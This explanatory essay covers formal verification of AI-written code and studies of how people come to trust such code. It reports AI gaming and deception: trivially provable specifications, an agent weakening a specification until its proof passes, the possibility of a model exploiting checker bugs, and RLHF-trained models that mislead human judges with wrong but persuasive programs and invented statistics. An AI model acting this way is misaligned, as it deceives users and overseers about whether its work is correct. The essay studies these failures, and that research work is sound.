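With these precautions, an agent can safely keep trying until its proof passes. Repeated attempts make a successful compile less informative, but they can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. In the odds formula, P(pass | wrong) stays at zero as long as "wrong" means that the program violates the statement.

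### A sorting function that returns an empty list

In the proof above, `a ≤ c` appears where an ordinary function would declare its return type. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type, so checking a proof is a form of type checking. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that code and proofs are written in the same language.

An ordinary type is a very weak theorem. When a type checker accepts a function declared `-> float`, it has established that any result the function returns will be a number. Type-constrained decoding enforces properties of this kind while the model writes code. These properties specify almost nothing about what the function is meant to do, but Lean lets a programmer state stronger ones.

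Suppose a user wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and specifies that the output must be in order. A model could deliver this:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function ignores its input and always returns the empty list. The theorem is that every number in the output is no larger than any number after it. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the theorem is true for every input, and Lean accepts the one-line proof even though the function is useless.

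The specification needs a second condition, that the output is a rearrangement of the input:

```lean
theorem sort_same_items (xs : List Nat) : (sort xs).Perm xs
```

For the list 3, 1, 2 this would mean that an empty list is a rearrangement of three numbers. That is false, so the model cannot prove the theorem unless it changes the function. Each addition to the specification excludes more wrong functions:

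| What the specification requires | Wrong functions that still satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The output is a list of whole numbers | One that returns the input unchanged, one that sorts backwards, one that returns an empty list |
| It is also in order | One that returns an empty list, one that drops repeated numbers |
| It also contains the same numbers, each as often as before | None |

If the last condition required only that the same values appear in both lists, a function that turns 2, 1, 1 into 1, 2 would satisfy it.

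For whole numbers, the full specification permits exactly one output for each input, but it does not limit how long the function takes. A function that tries one arrangement after another until it finds an ordered one would satisfy both theorems, even though a list of 20 different numbers has 2.4 quintillion arrangements. If a shop sorts its orders by price, the specification also does not determine which of two $30 orders comes first.

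A single functional test would have caught the empty-list function. The test gives it 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3, and anyone can see that this is right without knowing how to write a specification. Tests are therefore still useful alongside a proof, because they can show that the proved statement is too weak.

### When the checker has a bug

Lean's kernel is itself a program, and in July 2026 someone used a bug in it to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes the bug to a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's logic, and says the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. The false proof also passed a week-old version of an independent checker, but only because that version had a different bug.

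*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that have come with Lean since October. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still cause an error, so the developers made a second version in Rust. The same bug is unlikely to occur in both compilers.

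A model might look for a bug in the checker instead of writing a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not seen an agent try this without being told to. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes people turning to the new checker in November to confirm the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If several current checkers accept a proof, there is little reason to doubt that it proves its formal statement.

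### From fuzz tests to proofs

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far on existing software. With the verification company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes.

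A fuzz test is a short program that passes some bytes to a library. The project turned existing tests of this kind into theorems:

1. The fuzz test and the library become one compiled program for RISC-V, a type of processor.
2. A formal statement says that this program will exit normally for any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the test requires to be true).
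3. Claude writes a proof of the statement in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean.
4. Rocq's kernel checks the proof.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could cover a noticeable share of them.

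The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. That is too much text for people to review, but they don't need to because the kernel checks it.

Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory it had reserved. Proof attempts are good at finding such bugs because a proof must cover every input, including the rare ones that make the code fail. If Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies to the patched version, and a user who still runs the old one has no guarantee.

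The theorems cover only what each fuzz test calls, so a library may have bugs in functions that its tests never reach. They also assume a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time), a fixed amount of memory, and no library code loaded while the program runs, and they rely on a formal description of how Linux and the processor behave. A hardware fault could break any of the guarantees. Claude did not succeed with every program, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications that Claude could not prove.

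Compilers have bugs, and a proof about source code doesn't cover errors that the compiler adds. Proving facts about the compiled code avoids this problem. But these proofs apply only to RISC-V machine code, and most laptops and servers use other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a complete Linux program on x86, which most PCs use and whose instructions are harder to specify formally.

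### How the work compares with seL4

Before language models could write proofs, the standard example of verified software was seL4, the central part of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's project took only a few weeks, far less time than seL4, but its theorems are generally much weaker. The seL4 developers proved functional correctness, which means that the code does exactly what a detailed specification requires. Most of Claude's theorems establish only that a program doesn't crash. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy such a theorem, just as the empty list satisfied the first specification for sorting. Where a fuzz test contains assertions about the result, the proof covers those too.

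Claude went further in two smaller parts of the project. It proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format, and it wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves.

The proof assumes that description is correct, but it could be wrong, so the team checked it independently by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the disagreements were known edge cases.

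### Bugs outside the proof

A verified program can still fail in places that its theorems do not cover. In early 2026 AI agents rewrote zlib in Lean and proved the new version correct. One of the main theorems of this program, lean-zip, says that for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

```
decompress (compress data) = data
```

On its own, this statement has the same weakness as the first sorting specification. `compress` and `decompress` functions that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it without making the data smaller. Other theorems about lean-zip cover parts of the compression method, and the program also passed zlib's tests.

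kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when a Claude agent attacked lean-zip. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Over about 19 hours the agent ran the program more than 105 million times on altered inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code.

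It did find two bugs elsewhere. The first was in the code that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved any theorems. An archive records how much compressed data it contains, and the program used that figure without checking it. A 156-byte file could give this figure as several exabytes, causing the program to run out of memory and crash.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, so the program reserves 23 bytes and may then write far more. Proofs are supposed to exclude this kind of mistake, but the runtime is written in C++, and the theorems about lean-zip assume that it works.

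The results are good evidence for verification, because 105 million attempts failed where the theorems applied. They also show that a user needs to know exactly where the theorems apply. When the Ethereum Foundation announced Lean proofs about SP1, a virtual RISC-V processor, it listed what a reader still had to trust, including the formal description of the processor, the tools that translated the code into Lean, and the theorem statements.

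In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants developers to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and name the verified properties instead. A reader can confirm a reported bug by reproducing it, but a claim about all inputs fails if any definition behind it is wrong. Keles also thinks some software has no general definition of correctness to verify it against. A database has fairly clear rules, but much of what makes a user interface good is a matter of taste.

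### When a model writes the specification

The developers of seL4 spent years working out what to prove. A model can now write the specification, program and proof in minutes, and the checker will accept a valid proof even if the specification is weak.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects several measurements of how often this goes wrong. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells expert verification and so benefits if models cannot do it alone, but the figures come from other research groups.

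One of those groups runs SysMoBench, a benchmark in which models write formal descriptions of real software systems. The descriptions by leading models scored almost 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. When Claude was asked to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of a well-known research paper. Claude's description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd. In another case, a model's description kept both a server's old vote and its new one, while the real program overwrites the old vote when a new one arrives.

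A proof based on a separate formal description of a program can't show that the code people actually run is correct. The description can still help find bugs, because a developer can check each suspected bug against the real code. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, got 16 proposed fixes by asking Claude Opus 5.5 to describe another of the company's programs formally.

Even when a proof is about the real code, the specification can fail to capture what the code was meant to do. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Verus, a verification tool for Rust, in which specifications written by models left out assumptions about the input, allowed wrong outputs or ruled out correct ones. Other models that judged those specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

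A specification can also be provable only because its assumptions can never hold, which makes the proof worthless. In an example from the benchmark FaithformBench, a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The model's translation declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9, so the theorem never applies and Lean accepts a proof of it. The specially trained translation models all made silent changes of this sort, and those best at translating true claims made the most.

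When an agent wrote Lean statements for graduate-level mathematics, 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% matched their source. If both percentages are shares of all its attempts, about 68% of the statements that compiled matched their source.

For verified code, the corresponding number sets a floor. Let *q* be the chance that a proved specification says what the user meant, and *r* the chance that a program is right anyway when its specification is not. Then

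```
P(right | proof)  =  q + (1 − q) × r
```

With a *q* of 68% and an *r* of 50%, a program with a checked proof has an 84% chance of being right. But *q* can be lower among proved programs, because weak specifications are easier to prove. Suppose that 68 of 100 specifications are faithful, and that an agent proves all 32 weak ones but only half of the faithful ones. Only 34 of the 66 proved specifications are then faithful, so *q* falls to 52% even though every proof is valid. An agent that may edit the specification can lower *q* further by weakening the statement until a proof succeeds, which is another way of passing the check without doing the task.

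Taking the specification from something that already exists avoids part of this problem. Anthropic's project did this with fuzz tests, and Theorem's *lf-lean* did it for 1,276 verified translations from Rocq into Lean. In *lf-lean*, software reads the original code and generates the theorem that a valid translation must satisfy. The model then supplies the translation and the proof. Because the model doesn't write the theorem, it cannot weaken it to make the task easier. The method suits conversions and other changes that should preserve behaviour. Like Meta's tests, it assumes the existing code is correct and cannot help with a new program.

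### Whether the formal statement matches the prose

Mathematicians have met the same problem on a large scale in 2026, as AI companies have published hundreds of papers with Lean proofs attached. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, illustrates it with Fermat's Last Theorem, that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when *n* is 3 or more. If the statement is written in Lean for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, it looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0^3 + 0^3 equals 0^3. The false statement still compiles, although no proof of it would pass the kernel.

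In October OpenAI released a collection of papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code belonged with the papers, so readers who took a Lean file to mean that the main theorem had been checked were wrongly assuming something OpenAI had not claimed.

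Smaller projects make the mistake too. In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland applied Xena's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. The site has since corrected those statements.

A person who knows Lean can quickly spot the error in the Fermat example because the statement is only two lines long. Other statements are much longer. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones.

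In the author's view, the best evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem. The classification is meant to be a complete list, so a wrong definition would probably leave out a group that exists and make the theorem false. Forgetting a condition in a program's specification, however, leaves a weaker theorem that is still true, and in the calculation above, weak specifications were easier to prove. A successful proof is therefore good evidence that a statement is right when a small error would have made it false, but poor evidence that a list of requirements is complete.

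In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that a Lean check may give no confidence in the original prose. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow differs from the written proof it accompanies. They also prove that no computer can, in general, resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose.

That second result concerns a method that would work for every possible text, so it doesn't rule out checking one particular statement. The mismatch in the proof also matters less if the Lean statement is right, because the theorem then holds however it was proved, and only the written argument still needs checking. The mismatch matters even less to someone who wants a working program, because they don't need a written proof. They need the statement to match their intention and the proof to be about the code that will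 run.

Checking the statement takes considerable work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labour on a cryptography project went into the statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. For a full cryptographic protocol, a reviewer can have to read a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand, and had Claude display the Lean code next to the English statements, which made the review easier again. The reviewers then had to decide, line by line, whether the two meant the same thing, and no proof checker can confirm their judgement.

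## What people conclude from code that looks right

Few programs come with a proof of correctness. Usually someone reads the code, runs it or sees that its tests pass, and then decides whether to use it. Willison warned that polished code can lull that person into trusting it. If he is right, code that compiles and looks tidy can cause false assurance, or more confidence than the checks justify.

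To find out whether code gives people false assurance, researchers have to show them code, ask how sure they are that it is correct, and compare their answers with what the code does. Counting the errors in the code isn't enough, because false assurance is a belief people hold about it. Researchers also need to know whether people would have been just as sure of code that looked worse or had passed no check.

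### Two early experiments that disagree

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, most of them students, five short programming tasks that each carried a security risk. A random 33 of them could use an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The other 14 had to do without it, though everyone could search the web. These are the shares of answers that were secure:

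| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one directory only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, but the groups were small. The 3% is one person out of 33, and the 21% is three out of 14. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for participants' experience, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

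On every task, people with the assistant still rated the security of their own answers higher, on average, than people without it rated theirs. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it.

One participant did nearly everything Willison recommends. The assistant's code for signing messages lacked an import, so it stopped with an error. The participant identified the missing library from the error message, added it, wrote some tests and submitted the code when they passed. The code signed messages correctly, but it had a security flaw unrelated to anything in the error message or the tests.

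In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found much less harm. They asked 58 students to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C and gave half the students an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Three researchers then reviewed all the submissions together for security flaws. The students with the assistant had no higher a rate of severe flaws per line of code than the others, and by one measure their rate was 22% lower. The researchers concluded that any increase in severe flaws from using the assistant was at most 10%.

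One student handed in a suggestion from the assistant unchanged. Its job was to write an item's name into a space that another part of the program had reserved. In simplified form, the suggestion and a safe alternative look like this:

```c
sprintf(str, "%s", item_name);                       // writes the whole name
snprintf(str, MAX_ITEM_PRINT_LEN, "%s", item_name);  // stops at the limit
```

The first line passed the basic tests that came with the assignment, but a very long name would overrun the space reserved for it. Code that passed the tests but had security flaws was common in both groups. Functions that compiled had an average of 2.09 severe flaws without the assistant and 2.21 with it. For functions that also passed the tests, the averages were 2.14 and 2.24. Students in either group would have been wrong to take a pass as a sign of security.

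Differences between the two experiments could explain their results. Perry and colleagues gave participants two hours and let them copy whole answers from the assistant, while Sandoval and colleagues gave students two weeks and an assistant that offered only a few lines at a time. The tasks also required different knowledge. The assistant did the most harm where a safe answer depended on choosing a suitable cipher or library, and Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their own C task. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a third experiment, in which Asare and colleagues gave 25 students and professionals two tasks in C. People with GitHub Copilot wrote more secure code on the harder task, but Copilot had no effect on the easier one.

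Only Perry and colleagues' experiment bears directly on false assurance, because Sandoval and colleagues did not report how secure the students thought their code was. Both experiments are now dated. The Codex model, for example, often answered requests for C with JavaScript. But Perry and colleagues' finding still influences the debate. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers who started out before, during and after the spread of AI tools, cites it as a sign that assistants may be changing how developers think about security.

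### A larger experiment with Gemini

Jost and colleagues ran the closest recent counterpart. Through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, they recruited developers to write part of a small website in Python, where users register, log in and manage a list of links. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini and one used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security, then gave each program a point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided. Of the 159 developers, 138 delivered a program that worked:

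| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security score, out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Developers' own rating of security, out of 7 | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Stored passwords unsafely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Accepted forged requests | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The differences in security score were not statistically significant, though the difference between the paid version and no AI came close (p = 0.065). Gemini users did better at storing passwords, a well-known problem with a standard solution. Almost all the websites accepted forged requests, which another site can send through a logged-in user's browser. Only four developers mentioned protecting against this.

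Scores out of 5 and ratings out of 7 are not directly comparable, but developers who rate their work above 5 out of 7 presumably do not expect it to have three of the five weaknesses. The group without AI was about as overconfident as the others. Gemini users were slightly more confident in their code, which was also slightly more secure. The experiment therefore does not reproduce Perry and colleagues' finding that the assistant lowered security and raised confidence.

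The researchers in this study excluded 30 people after the work was done, mostly because they had used the wrong tool for their group, so the groups may differ in more than their access to Gemini. The sample was large enough to detect a medium effect but could have missed a small one. The Gemini versions are old by late 2026, and the developers asked a chatbot for help instead of handing the job to an agent.

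### Programs trained to pass a reviewer's tests

A model could also learn to produce code that people wrongly accept. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards output that people rate highly. If people cannot tell a correct answer from one that merely seems correct, the training rewards both. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with programs:

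1. They trained a small model, DeepSeek-Coder 7B, on correct solutions to difficult programming problems.
2. They watched students judge programs and found that the students relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average.
3. They trained the model further, rewarding it whenever its program passed the two simplest official tests for the problem.
4. Ten students judged programs from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes for each, could run the program on inputs of their own, and earned up to $9 for a correct verdict.
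5. The researchers compared the verdicts with the full set of official tests, about 34 per problem.

The programming model never received human ratings. The two tests replaced the human judge, and their results correlated with the students' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The `mean` function passes both of its tests, so it could also earn the full reward.

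After the training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, although the share of correct ones had barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after, the students accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. If they had also approved every correct program, the odds formula for a passed check would give these values for a student's approval:

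```
before the training   1 / 0.296  ≈  3.4
after the training    1 / 0.479  ≈  2.1
```

If half the programs were correct and the students approved all of those, an approved program would have a 77% chance of being correct before the training but only a 68% chance after it. The real chances are lower because the students rejected some correct programs.

The later programs won approval by passing the students' own tests, not by looking better. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students found them harder to follow and relied more on running them. The earlier wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but some of the later wrong ones passed all three to five of the student's tests. In one pair, the later program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier one 58.3%, yet only the later one passed all the student's tests.

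The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the result. But there were only ten students, and the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model on the full set of official tests. It solved more problems, and people accepted its wrong programs far less often. The trouble therefore came from rewarding the model for passing too few tests.

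### The same training applied to prose

Wen and colleagues also ran the experiment on prose. A model chose one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it. Then 35 English speakers, with the story in front of them, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Here the model's reward did come from human judgement, through software trained to imitate it. One version of the software imitated people who had judged similar arguments, and the other imitated general preferences among chatbot answers.

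| Wrong output | Accepted before the training | Accepted after it |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Arguments, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Arguments, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |

People accepted wrong programs less often than wrong prose, both before and after the training. After it, the readers of prose accepted more than half of the wrong answers. This fits Willison's view that code is easier to check. But the people judging code could run it, and they also had two advantages that don't come from code itself, since they were trained programmers and had more than three times as long. The comparison does not show which of these three advantages helped.

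Wrong answers in prose and in code also persuaded people in different ways. In prose, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and kept its argument consistent. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the reader cited those statistics as a reason to agree. In code, it wrote programs that were harder to read but more persuasive when people ran them.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in their ICLR Blogposts post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that faults in the training produced much of this effect. The software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer, and the software that set the reward was not given the stories. A model that cannot find the right answer, and gets no extra reward for giving it, can improve only by arguing better. When the critics repeated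 the version with the general reward, using complete stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no improvement. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real judges often lack the full picture too.

The objection is weaker for programs. The critics inspected the programming part of the experiment but did not rerun it, and they repeated neither human study. They found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code, which would explain why the programs became harder to read. But the reward for passing two simple tests, not the limit, explains why wrong programs passed the students' tests so often. The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore plausible, but it comes from one small model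 and ten students, so its size may not be typical.

### Choosing between two patches that both work

A reviewer who prefers one patch to another may be responding to its correctness or to its style. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) ruled out differences in correctness as far as they could. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each fix four real security flaws in Java projects. All eight patches compiled and passed the relevant tests, and the researchers checked by hand that each patch removed the flaw without changing anything else.

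The participants saw both patches for each flaw and learned that both compiled and passed. They rated the patches, chose one and explained their choice. The researchers kept the answers of 79 students and 14 professionals, who made 372 choices in all.

Security was the most common reason participants gave for choosing a patch, at 45% of the explanations, even though every patch had passed the researchers' security check. One participant rejected a patch because its filter "can probably be bypassed". Another 36% of the explanations mentioned how easy the patch was to understand, 8% mentioned more or better comments, and another 8% mentioned better structure. When a participant understood one patch better than the other by one point on a five-point scale, the odds of choosing it were about 2.5 times as high, with the other ratings held equal.

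So readable code does attract reviewers. That preference is reasonable in itself, because someone will have to maintain the patch, and a reader who understands a fix is more likely to see what is wrong with it. The experiment included no wrong patches, so it cannot show whether a clear explanation would also persuade reviewers to accept one. The patches also differed in many ways, including length, structure and method.

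The researchers did vary the stated author independently of the code. After each choice, they told the participant that a person had written one of the two patches and an AI the other, and they switched the labels between groups. In fact, AI had written both. Participants tended to switch to the patch with the human label. Some admitted to the bias, though most ignored the label when they explained their final decision. Being told that an AI wrote the code made some reviewers more suspicious of it, even after it had passed the tests, so reviewers do not simply trust whatever an AI produces.

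### What developers say and what they do

Surveys find that AI code is widely used and widely doubted, but the companies behind these surveys often have a commercial interest in the results. GitHub, which sells Copilot, reported that 92% of developers in the United States use AI tools for programming, according to Jost and colleagues. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that 56.4% of software professionals consider insecure suggestions common, citing Snyk, which sells tools for finding security flaws. Both figures can still be right, because developers can use a tool they distrust if they check its output, but neither figure measures how many developers check.

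Jost and colleagues asked the same people about trust and use. Gemini's users rated their trust in it to write secure code at 4.2 for the free version and 4.1 for the paid one, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). They estimated that they had adopted 57% and 56% of its suggestions, respectively. Many explained in written answers why they made heavy use of a tool they trusted only moderately. Of the developers who answered, 41 said they trusted suggestions that they could verify with their own knowledge or other sources, and another 24 said they checked the suggestions because they did not trust them.

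This checking did little to prevent some weaknesses in the finished programs. Developers can only look for dangers they know about, and hardly any mentioned forged requests. One developer trusted Gemini's code because they did not know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure. Another said, "it is their paid version, so it must generate good code, right?"

Perry and colleagues recorded what people copied, which is better evidence than asking them to estimate it afterwards. On the encryption task, participants with no security experience copied 22% of the assistant's outputs into their own code, while those with some experience copied 9%. On the database task, the rates were 25% and 7%. On the task of opening files from one directory, participants who wrote secure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 1.5 on average, and those who wrote insecure answers rated it at 4.0.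 Misplaced trust may have led people to accept bad code, but those who knew the subject may also have been warier and better at the task.

People miss many errors even when they check code deliberately. The students in Wen and colleagues' study knew that many of the programs were wrong, had money at stake and spent about nine minutes on each program. They still accepted 30% of the wrong programs that the model wrote before the misleading training. All of these students would count as careful in a survey of whether developers review AI code before using it.

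### Does passing a check cause the confidence?

Four of these experiments measured what people believed about code or which code they accepted. They differ in what the researchers changed:

| Experiment | What changed | Did correctness stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Access to an assistant | No |
| Jost and colleagues | Access to Gemini | No |
| Wen and colleagues | The training of the model that wrote the programs | Yes, in the comparison of wrong programs |
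| Iannone and colleagues | The supposed author of a patch | Yes |

None of the four studies varied only the appearance of the code, or only whether people saw it pass a check. The extra confidence of participants in Perry and colleagues' study could have come from tidy code, a successful run, the assistant's reputation or having thought less about the problem. One participant did give the form of the code as a reason for trusting the assistant, saying "it used library functions".

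In the study by Jost and colleagues, 17 developers said they trusted Gemini because its suggestions were mostly correct or worked as expected, and 26 said they distrusted it because some did not work. Twelve said they trusted it because of its explanations, including one who mentioned the comments in the code. More developers therefore cited whether the code worked than how well Gemini explained it. But people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons, and these developers were recalling theirs after they had finished the work.

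Wen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to separating the two causes. The later wrong programs were less readable than the earlier ones but passed more simple tests. Approval rose by 18 points, which suggests that the students were responding more to the passed tests than to tidiness. Because both features changed together, the experiment cannot show how much approval tidier versions of the same wrong programs would have received.

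A cleaner test would use the same wrong program throughout. Researchers could prepare two versions of the `mean` function, one with clear names and comments and one without. They would tell half the readers of each version that it had passed its two tests, and tell the other half nothing about tests. Because the function is equally wrong in all four cases, any difference in confidence between the groups would come from the code's appearance or from being told that it passed. Repeating the experiment with a correct version of the function would show whether tidy code also helps readers recognise correct code.

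Some of the added confidence would be justified, because a pass is often real evidence. On the rough figures for SWE-bench Verified, passing the tests should raise a reader's confidence from 50% to about 74%, but a successful compile should hardly raise it when nearly all wrong programs compile. Readers who also moved to 74% after a successful compile would be far too confident. Experimenters would therefore have to tell readers which check the code had passed and see whether their confidence depends on it. METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests, which suggests that people who know a project well do not accept code just because it passes.
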